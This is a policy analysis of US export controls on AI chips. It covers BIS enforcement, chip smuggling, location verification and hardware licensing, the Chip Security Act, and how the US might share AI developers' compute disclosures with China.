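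In its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requested $239 million for defense-related work, about double the 2024 amount. For 2027, it requested nearly 290 more enforcement agents and 40 more officers abroad, according to Mondaq. Kessler told a House committee in July 2026 that his enforcement unit was overburdened, according to Legis1, which covers Congress. Two weeks later, senators wrote to BIS about its staffing and a slowdown in enforcement, in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published.

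BIS needs the Chinese government's cooperation to visit anyone in China, so more officers would not solve the problem there. In 2023 it put 31 parties in China on its Unverified List because it could not schedule timely checks on them. Being on the list makes it harder for a party to receive exports. Asked about such delays more recently, Peters said he had "not yet seen evidence" of long obstruction but agreed that waiting a year would be unreasonable.

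Access to the building may not reveal much about how the chips will be used either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls it "structurally very difficult" to verify how a buyer in China intends to use chips, partly because civilian and military work overlap there. This is already a practical problem because H200s have begun shipping to China, as Kessler confirmed at the July hearing.

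An officer can count servers in an afternoon and compare their serial numbers with the license. To learn what the servers had been used for, the officer would need the operator's logs and enough time and expertise to understand them.

BIS can also compare reports from different companies. If Nvidia reports that it shipped 10,000 chips to a data center and the data center reports 9,000, one of them has to explain the difference. Nvidia also does its own checks at customers' sites after delivery. A false count is therefore risky unless the seller and the buyer collude.

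Reports about training are harder to check against other records, but BIS could do so when the developer rents its chips. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long and how they are connected, for billing. Software trained on such data has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. The customers in that test were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who were. Still, BIS could compare a developer's report of a three-month training run with the cloud company's bills. Google trains on its own chips in its own buildings, so BIS would have no other company's records to check.

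For a company like Google, an employee may be the most likely source of information. A large training run involves many engineers, any of whom could tell BIS that a report was false. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would set up a whistleblower program to catch smugglers (NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026)). The bill still needed the House's approval. A disclosure scheme could include a similar program.

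### What smuggling suggests about the odds

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers got more than 450,000 advanced AI chips past BIS and into China in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in March 2026 with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

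The total is uncertain because researchers have to infer it partly from known cases. Feldgoise compares smuggling to an iceberg and says it makes a big difference whether 50 or 90 percent is under water. These percentages are illustrations, but in the compliance model they would put the chance of discovery at 50 or 10 percent. At 10 percent, the imaginary cloud company would barely be deterred even while waiting for its whole order. The chance of punishment is lower still, because BIS does not punish everyone it discovers.

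The penalties look small beside the trade. At $30,000 each, 450,000 chips would be worth $13.5 billion. BIS's penalties for 2024 and 2025 came to $340 million on goods of every kind. (That leaves out prison sentences and confiscated property, and some of the cases will take years to reach a court.)

Smugglers are a poor guide to how licensed companies behave, though. They never accepted a condition, BIS often does not know who they are, and they do not expect to apply for a license next year. Nvidia or Microsoft has much more to lose. Smuggling matters to licensed trade mainly because it gives a punished buyer another way to get chips. A Chinese cloud company that can replace its licensed H200s on the black market, even at a higher price, has less reason to report honestly about them.

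### Taking approval away from chipmakers in China

In 2025, the United States moved to revoke approvals held by some of the world's largest chipmakers. That August, BIS announced that it would end the VEU status of Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an, an SK Hynix plant in Wuxi, and a plant in Dalian that SK Hynix had bought from Intel. Days later, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC said that its factory in Nanjing would lose its approval too. According to the law firm Miller Chevalier, the Samsung and SK Hynix plants lost their VEU status at the end of the year.

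BIS said it was closing a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage. It did not accuse the plants' owners of breaking a condition. The plants would need licenses for the American tools and parts they had been importing freely. BIS intended to approve what they needed to keep running, but not what they needed to expand or modernize.

This was a serious threat to the companies. Samsung makes a large part of its flash memory in Xi'an, and a chip factory needs a constant supply of spare parts. Without better tools, the plants would also have slowly fallen behind their competitors.

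The United States also stood to lose. Applied Materials, Lam Research and other American companies sell tools to these factories. BIS expected about 1,000 extra license applications a year, which its staff would have had to review. South Korea, a close ally, wanted its two largest chipmakers left alone. Buyers everywhere would have paid more for memory if the plants had stopped.

By early January 2026, the US government had approved all three companies to bring in American tools for the coming year, according to Reuters and TSMC. The factories kept working, but the companies now have to reapply each year. This gives BIS more leverage than an open-ended approval did, but makes it hard for the companies to plan factories that should run for decades.

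The operator of a foreign data center might conclude from this that Washington will hesitate to cut off a company whose products it needs. The operator might also conclude that good behavior offers limited protection, since these companies lost their status without breaking any condition that BIS publicly identified.

### Checking where a chip is

BIS would catch more breaches, and could make fewer visits, if it could verify chips' locations remotely. The leading method, which BIS suggested in the AI Diffusion Rule, is to time a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key that identifies it, and the server measures how long the reply takes.

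Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip can be at most 100 kilometers from a server for each millisecond of the round trip between them. If a chip licensed for Johor answers a server in nearby Singapore within 3 milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometers away. Even Hainan, in the far south of China, is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds.

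A dishonest operator can delay a chip's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a quick reply is good evidence of where the chip is, as long as nobody has copied its key. A slow reply may mean only that the network was busy. Dunlap, a former senior BIS agent, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that companies would get many "false positives", each of which BIS would have to investigate. He preferred more end-use checks and better paperwork.

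CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* compares signal timing with several alternatives, including satellite positioning, video inspections and asking owners to mail chips in. It concludes that only timing and physical inspections are currently good enough. It simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing in any of them. It still recommends sending inspectors to follow up on suspicious results, because it considers timing seriously limited. Timing is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not one data center in Johor from another.

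The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington research group, estimated in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a software scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET, writing after chips had become far more numerous, calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial".

The technology has moved from proposals into use. Developers have demonstrated signal timing on Nvidia's H100s, according to Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. In 2025, Nvidia introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which combines signal delays with other data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool so that they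 could prove to BIS auditors which chips they had and where. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, calls the wider program a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if every one were a GB300, that would be only about 2 percent of the world's AI computing power. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no date for the new requirement. Nvidia also runs the system itself, so it would be gathering evidence that its own customers, and possibly its own sales staff, had broken the rules. To avoid such conflicts of interest, CSET recommends giving that job to an outside party certified by BIS.

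A chip's location does not show who is using it or for what. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats location, user and use as separate things to verify. In the earlier Malaysian example, a developer in Shanghai took over 400 chips from a German carmaker without anyone moving them, so the chips would have passed every location check.

### Measuring and limiting what a chip does

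A chip that kept a reliable count of its own calculations would help with that problem, because someone could compare the count with a developer's report. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for its operations. But engineers built them to find faults, and people who can access the chip's built-in software can also access the counters, so they would be poor evidence against a developer determined to cheat.

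Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility and finds that the least developed are the ones an international agreement would need most, such as secure counters and proof of what a model was trained on. A leading chip company might need 18 months to four years to develop a secure counter, and it could take four more years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work began now, the counters would be common sometime between 2032 and 2034.

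Another proposal would let a government keep its leverage after delivery. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "offline licensing", in which a chip works only while it holds a valid digital license. The license could expire after, say, three months or a set number of calculations, and the company would have to obtain another.

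This would change the worst case in the compliance model. The cloud company with nothing more on order stood to lose only a $20 million fine. If its installed chips would earn another $380 million over their lives, and BIS could decline to renew their licenses, it would stand to lose $400 million. A 10 percent chance of punishment would then be enough to make it comply.

No chipmaker appears to have sold AI chips that a government can switch off in this way. The hardware would have to withstand tampering by owners who have plenty of time to take it apart and perhaps a state's help. Ansari thinks it is more realistic to make tampering visible, as nuclear inspectors do with seals, than to make it impossible. But officers would still have to inspect the chips for signs of tampering, when there are too few officers and China controls their visits.

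### The Chip Security Act

Congress may require some of this. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would originally have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips, according to Legis1. It would also have made license holders report any chips that were diverted or tampered with. A version that the House Rules Committee (2025) published that August kept both requirements but gave the department a year.

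The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version in March 2026, without opposition. It lets the Commerce Department choose among several "chip security mechanisms", which include inspections, statements by companies and signal timing (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). The department would have up to a year to require one. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the inspections need only be "periodic", not random or at short notice, so an operator could prepare for them. The department could fix this weakness when it writes the rules.

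In July, the bill was on its way into the Senate's version of the annual defense act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Rehman reported on November 18 that lawmakers were still negotiating and expected a final text in December. The bill had not become law by early December.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced its own tracking requirement, which makes it hard to maintain that tracking is infeasible, at least for Nvidia's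 newer chips.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that location features could give hackers a new way into the chips and the systems they run. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the features, replies that chips already send out a lot of data on temperature and power use, and that adding location would take little technical change. That is a reasonable answer for software that only replies to a timing signal. It is less reassuring for a chip with a built-in off switch, because anyone who stole the means of issuing licenses could hold thousands of data centers to ransom.

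Buyers' trust depends on the same distinction. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Nvidia has treated fears of tracking and fears of backdoors as one problem, because either could drive away foreign customers. China's internet regulator had already questioned the company about both. However, a location check can help an honest buyer. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable proof of location might spare countries such as Malaysia from wider restrictions, since Washington would have less reason to suspect every chip sent there.

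A foreign buyer would be much warier of chips that stop working unless the US government renews their licenses. An American developer might mind less, since it is already subject to American law, but the Chip Security Act would not cover the chips it uses at home.

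## Whether a government could offer the disclosures to a rival state

Even if BIS held accurate reports from every leading American developer and could punish anyone who lied to it, China would learn nothing from the reports until Washington shared some of the information. China would then have little reason to relax unless it believed what Washington told it.

Imagine a report that a developer has been training a model on 150,000 chips in Ohio since March. The US government could do any of the following:

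- give China the report itself, perhaps with some details removed
- give China a summary of many such reports, or simply its word that developers have reported every training run above a certain size
- let Chinese or international inspectors visit the site in Ohio.

### The confidentiality rule

ECRA's enforcement section requires the Commerce Department to withhold from "public disclosure" whatever it obtains through license applications, reporting requirements and its other work under the statute. The rule also covers the licenses, which helps explain the secrecy around the Gulf approvals. The Secretary of Commerce can allow release by finding that it is in the national interest. Congressional committees can see the information if their chair or senior minority member asks, and the department can share it with other federal agencies case by case.

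ECRA neither authorizes the department to give this information to foreign governments nor forbids it. A company that wanted to stop the department could point to another part of the U.S. Code, which expressly lets officials share national-security information with the government of a "United States ally or partner". The company would argue that this provision shows Congress knew how to authorize such sharing, and that China is neither an ally nor a partner.

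The department would probably win this argument. A confidential note to the Chinese embassy is not public disclosure. The Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* similarly concluded that the previous export statute's confidentiality rule kept trade information from the public but not from other federal agencies. ECRA's list of protected material also includes information "furnished in connection with any international agreement", so Congress seems to have expected the department to furnish some information under such agreements. And if the Secretary may publish a report in the national interest, it would be strange to bar him from showing it to one government.

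### Handing over the reports

The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authority. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that a company cannot sue directly under that act but can challenge the disclosure under the general law on agency decisions. ECRA exempts the Commerce Department from most of that general law, so a developer might have trouble getting a court to hear its complaint.

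A developer could claim compensation under the Constitution if the government disclosed its trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may have to pay if it discloses trade secrets it had promised to protect, but not if the company submitted them knowing that officials might disclose them. The Bureau of Industry and Security would therefore be less likely to owe compensation if it stated in the license condition, before collecting any reports, that it might share them with China.

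Companies would object strongly. In a case under the previous export statute, published by Justia, the Commerce Department refused even to name license holders, because it had assured them of confidentiality and feared that the names, combined with other available information, could reveal competitively significant facts. A report on a training run is much more sensitive than a name, since a Chinese competitor could learn from it when to expect the next American model and how much computing power went into it.

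The US government would have its own reason to withhold the disclosures, since a report detailed enough to be convincing might describe technology that BIS restricts to keep it out of China. The government could remove those details, but Chinese officials would then wonder what else it had removed.

### Giving the government's word

A government could avoid most of these problems by offering a summary. U.S. Congress' *119th Congress Public Law 34*, passed in 2025, requires reports to Congress on certain license applications and end-use checks. It exempts the details from public disclosure but not the aggregate statistics. Under a similar rule for arms exports, described in eCFR's *Disclosure of information*, the State Department keeps license applications confidential but must normally disclose the countries, types of weapons and quantities.

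Totals reveal more about individual companies when there are few of them. If the US government said that American developers had three training runs under way that each exceeded 10²⁷ operations, Chinese analysts could probably guess which companies were running them.

The government could also simply vouch for the reports. A president needs no new statute to tell China's leader that American developers have reported all their large training runs and that officials have checked the reports. But China would have no way to test the statement.

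Cryptography offers a partial remedy. Philippe, Glaser and Felten proposed in 2019 that nuclear states exchange encrypted declarations and reveal them step by step. Washington could similarly give China a digital fingerprint of each company's report that would not reveal the contents. If a dispute arose, Washington could disclose the report itself, and China could confirm that nobody had altered it since the fingerprint was made, though not that it had been true.

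### Letting someone inspect

ECRA lets the Secretary inspect sites before granting a license and after a shipment, but it does not give foreign inspectors a right to enter American companies' premises. BIS could try to create that right by making a company's license conditional on admitting a named auditor.

Export law could itself hinder inspections. Showing controlled technology to a Chinese inspector in an American data center might require a deemed-export license from BIS, and so might showing it to a Brazilian working for an international agency. BIS could issue the licenses or create an exception, but it would have to decide in advance what the inspectors could see.

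### Why Beijing might not believe it

Even if license conditions discourage companies from lying to the US government, that government could still lie to China. To conceal a training run, it could waive the developer's reporting duty, leave the run out of the summary or move the work to a classified site. The developer would not have broken any license condition, so the threat of losing its license would not prevent the concealment.

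This is a more serious problem than any gap in the confidentiality rules, and BIS's broad discretion adds to it. The Secretary decides what serves the national interest and can revise a license without notice. The President must notify two congressional committees before amending the EAR but does not need their approval. An administration could therefore start sharing reports within weeks, and the next could stop just as quickly.

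Recent US controls have changed too quickly to reassure a Chinese planner. The AI Diffusion Rule lasted four months before the government stopped enforcing it, G42's license requirement lasted eight months, and the order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June and had to withdraw it days later because of the order. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* quotes the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, warning against relying on a single option. A rival would have even more reason than an ally to avoid such reliance.

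Outsiders also do not know exactly why the government acted. The government cited a jailbreak, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, some people attribute the order to Anthropic's sharing a powerful version of its model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. The terms of the settlement are secret too, so China could not tell whether a future summary covered everything Anthropic had promised to report.

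China also distrusts American motives. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had sought AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that they expected it to tighten its controls further. From that point of view, BIS is a poor choice to deliver the disclosures, because China would have to trust an account of American AI from the office whose November rule is openly meant to slow Chinese AI.

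### Ways to make the promise firmer

Congress could write the reporting and sharing duties into a statute, which a later president could not cancel alone. But Congress seems more likely to forbid sharing developers' reports with China than to require it. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from using its funds for bilateral cooperation with China without specific authorization, and the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority.

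BIS could publish the conditions instead. China could then see what the companies had to report and notice if BIS changed the rule. China would not notice a private waiver, so BIS would also have to publish the number of waivers, even if it withheld the recipients' names.

Reciprocity would give Washington a reason to keep its word. If each government sent its report on the same day and either could stop when the other did, neither could end the exchange without losing information. That incentive lasts only while both value what they receive. A government that already learns most of it from spies or satellites would lose little by ending the exchange.

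Only an outside auditor addresses the risk that the government itself is lying. The consultant at KAUST and the location checkers that CSET proposes would need approval from BIS, so they would reassure the US government but not China's. China would want a say in choosing the auditor, and American companies would want assurance that the auditor would not pass their secrets to competitors.

The auditor might need to learn only whether a chip is in use, not what it is computing. Belfield describes a proposal by Yonadav Shavit in which the auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would still need a complete list of chips to choose from, and China would have to trust that list.

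### Older arrangements in which the importer reassured the exporter

The United States has long relied on other governments' assurances about its technology. In four such arrangements, the importing country gave most of the assurances.

In 2004 the Commerce Department and China's commerce ministry exchanged letters on end-use visits. An American officer asks to visit a Chinese buyer, and the ministry arranges the visit and sends someone along. For many licensed exports worth more than $50,000, the seller also needs a statement from the ministry about the end user. The visits depend on Chinese goodwill, but American pressure has had some effect. In October 2022 BIS announced that it would put companies on its Unverified List if their government delayed a check for 60 days, and that it could later move them to the Entity List. In August 2023 it removed 27 Chinese parties from the Unverified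 List after completing checks.

That month the two ministries also set up an exchange of information on export control enforcement, which American officials described as a way to reduce misunderstanding of US policy. Unusually, the exporter was explaining its rules to the importer, but it was not reporting on American companies.

Satellite launches involved closer control. A 1993 agreement on satellite technology safeguards allowed China to launch American-made satellites on its rockets while Americans controlled access to the satellites around the clock. In February 1996 a Long March rocket carrying Intelsat 708 crashed near the launch site. Americans could not reach the wreckage for hours and never recovered the satellite's encryption boards. Congress later required Defense Department monitors for such launches, at the exporter's expense.

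The safeguards for exported supercomputers came closest to what a government would need for AI. In the late 1990s, BIS's predecessor, the Bureau of Export Administration, could choose from a published list of conditions for high-performance computers. These could require security staff to review usage logs daily, keep out unapproved users, and stop a running program so that someone could inspect it. The Commerce Department could also ask the importing government to certify the buyer's end use and safeguards. That government would then be vouching for someone else's computing, but only to the country that had supplied the computer.

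Before major nuclear exports, US law requires an agreement in which the importing country promises peaceful use and accepts limits on passing the material on. The United States and China signed one in 1985, but Congress then barred exports under it until the President certified that China had given satisfactory assurances about its own nuclear dealings. President Clinton did so only in January 1998, after China had promised not to begin new nuclear cooperation with Iran. The prospect of buying American reactors helped persuade China to make that promise, which applied to Chinese companies.

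Under an export license, the importer gives assurances to the exporting country and can lose its next shipment if it breaks them. With disclosure through AI licensing, the United States would instead be giving China assurances about American companies. China supplies neither those companies' chips nor their permission to operate, so it would have no export license to cancel if Washington misled it about a training run in Ohio.

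### Inspections of the exporter's own companies

Nuclear inspections offer one precedent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections, but in 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civil nuclear plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly because countries such as West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would put only their industries at a disadvantage. The resulting agreement took effect in 1980. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses private plants, required the companies to report and give inspectors access, while the government kept the right to exclude sites connected with national security.

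The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further because it covers rivals on equal terms, and both the United States and China are members. American chemical companies send declarations to BIS, and the government passes the required information to the treaty organization in The Hague. The U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information* protects the companies' secrets but makes an exception for the organization's Technical Secretariat. Another section sets civil penalties for prohibited acts relating to inspections. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the government can also disclose confidential business information to the public if it finds that this serves the national interest.

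This is good evidence that the US government can compel private companies to give truthful information to a body that includes rival states. But it did so with a treaty and a statute that apply to chemical plants whether or not they export anything. An AI disclosure scheme that relied only on export licenses would have no such treaty or statute behind it.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

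The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but so far have not agreed to share information about companies. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that their May talks in Beijing produced no signed agreement. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they held their first formal AI dialogue in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

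After President Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists a communication channel for AI incidents and an AI Dialogue on "risks and benefits", with another session in November. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that the governments had not explained which incidents would count or what they would tell each other.

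Washington could use companies' reports to warn Beijing through the incident channel. If a model at a private American laboratory attacked a Chinese hospital's computers, the President could not warn Beijing unless the laboratory had told the government. Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity is a start, but it covers only one company.

Export controls on AI chips were not among the eight outcomes. Li (2026), in *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US*, a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes analysts who said the talks had yet to touch on semiconductor controls. However, the dialogue is part of the trade talks, which Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead, and Bessent's department also helped write the November rule on remote access. The two officials could therefore trade disclosures for chips if their leaders wanted them to, but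 a dispute over tariffs could just as easily interrupt the disclosures.

The United States and China have traded concessions on export controls before. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China agreed to effectively eliminate its controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. In return, the United States suspended a rule that extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. In September 2026 the two countries extended their truce by only two months, to January 10, 2027. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they were still working to restore rare-earth supplies at the time.

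Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the remote-access rule took effect. They agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted the new chip restrictions among the threats to the détente.

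The day after the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). But each government commands its own armed forces, so it can keep this promise without obtaining reports from private developers.

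### What China could offer in return

The Chinese government has little need for export licenses to learn about its developers. Under rules from 2023, companies must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the Chinese public generative AI that could influence opinion. The rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally, but the government has many other ways to get information from a Chinese company.

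China can also use export law. Its Export Control Law of 2020 covers technology as well as goods. That year the government added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technologies, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. It could require a developer to describe a model before transferring the model's weights abroad.

China's rare-earth controls could give it information about American companies. In October 2025 it announced case-by-case review of rare-earth exports for making advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses, but it later suspended the measure. Applicants would have had to tell the Chinese government how they intended to use the materials, so China would have learned something without having to trust what Washington told it. It would have learned mostly about manufacturing, though, because AI developers seldom buy rare earths themselves.

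China can probably compel disclosure more easily than the United States can, but it would have more trouble convincing the other side that its disclosures are true. An American company can challenge its government in court, its engineers can talk to reporters, and members of Congress can demand documents. Secrecy around licenses weakens these checks, but they still make a false official statement riskier. Washington would have fewer independent sources to check a Chinese statement against, so it would probably ask for more inspections in China than it wanted to allow at home.

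Beijing might well prefer a different trade, in which it offers reports on Chinese clusters in return for a promise of no new chip restrictions. According to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, it was looking to prevent new American tariffs and export controls after the May summit. Such a promise would be hard to combine with BIS's enforcement, since Washington would be giving up some of the power it uses to make companies report.

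### One offer in detail

Suppose the two governments start with large clusters, which are easier to check than training runs. Every January and July, each sends the other a confidential list of AI clusters on its territory that can perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. That was the threshold in BIS's 2024 proposal, and it equals the combined speed of about 100,000 H200s. The list gives each cluster's location, owner and approximate computing power, but not its customers, chip types or models. An auditor acceptable to both governments visits two sites a year in each country.

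1. **Conditional permission.** BIS could let American companies keep their license-free access to chips in the UAE only if they reported their large clusters at home. To connect the domestic reports with exports, BIS could limit each company's foreign computing power to a share of its total, as the AI Diffusion Rule did. A formal agreement with China would also help, since ECRA names fulfilling "declared international obligations" as a reason to restrict exports.

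2. **Reach.** The condition falls on whoever owns the cluster, so BIS does not have to pursue every developer that rents one. The five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power are all on the UAE list, as is xAI. A company that builds only in the United States and wants nothing from BIS could stay out. Washington would have to describe its list as incomplete or find another law that covers such companies.

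3. **Content.** Running at 40 percent of its peak speed for six months, a cluster at the threshold could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, some 30 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. China would therefore know roughly the largest training run that each site could complete before the next list. It would not know whether anyone was training a model there or what the model could do, and a developer might combine several sites.

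4. **Enforcement.** Both governments could check much of the list themselves. At the Gulf ratio of 500,000 chips per gigawatt, even a cluster of 40,000 GB300s, which would roughly meet the threshold, needs about 80 megawatts, and satellites can often see the buildings and power equipment. Suppose the United States has 20 such clusters and Chinese analysts have already found 12. If Washington left one off its list at random, the chance that China would fail to notice would be 40 percent. With two omissions the chance falls to 15 percent, and with four to about 1 percent. Washington would naturally omit the best-hidden sites, so the real odds would be better for a cheat. Military sites are the obvious case. The two governments could exclude them openly, as the nuclear agreement does, but each would then worry about what the other kept there.

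5. **Lawful sharing.** BIS could state in the condition that it will give the list to China, which would weaken any claim for compensation. The Secretary could also find that sharing serves the national interest. Companies often announce their large data centers anyway, so they would give up less than if they had to describe a model. The auditor's visits would need more legal work, including export licenses for foreign inspectors.

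6. **Durability.** A president could cancel the arrangement at any time, but data centers take many months to build and last for years. A list that China received in January would still be useful the following winter, whereas a report on a training run might be out of date by summer. This makes the offer less vulnerable to a sudden reversal than most.

The lists would be lopsided, because the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. China might also fear that BIS would use its list to look for smuggled chips. Leaving out chip types would help only a little, since BIS could compare China's total with its own estimate of legal sales and domestic production. To get an honest list, the United States might have to promise not to use it to enforce export controls, and China would have to trust BIS, the agency that enforces them, to keep that promise.
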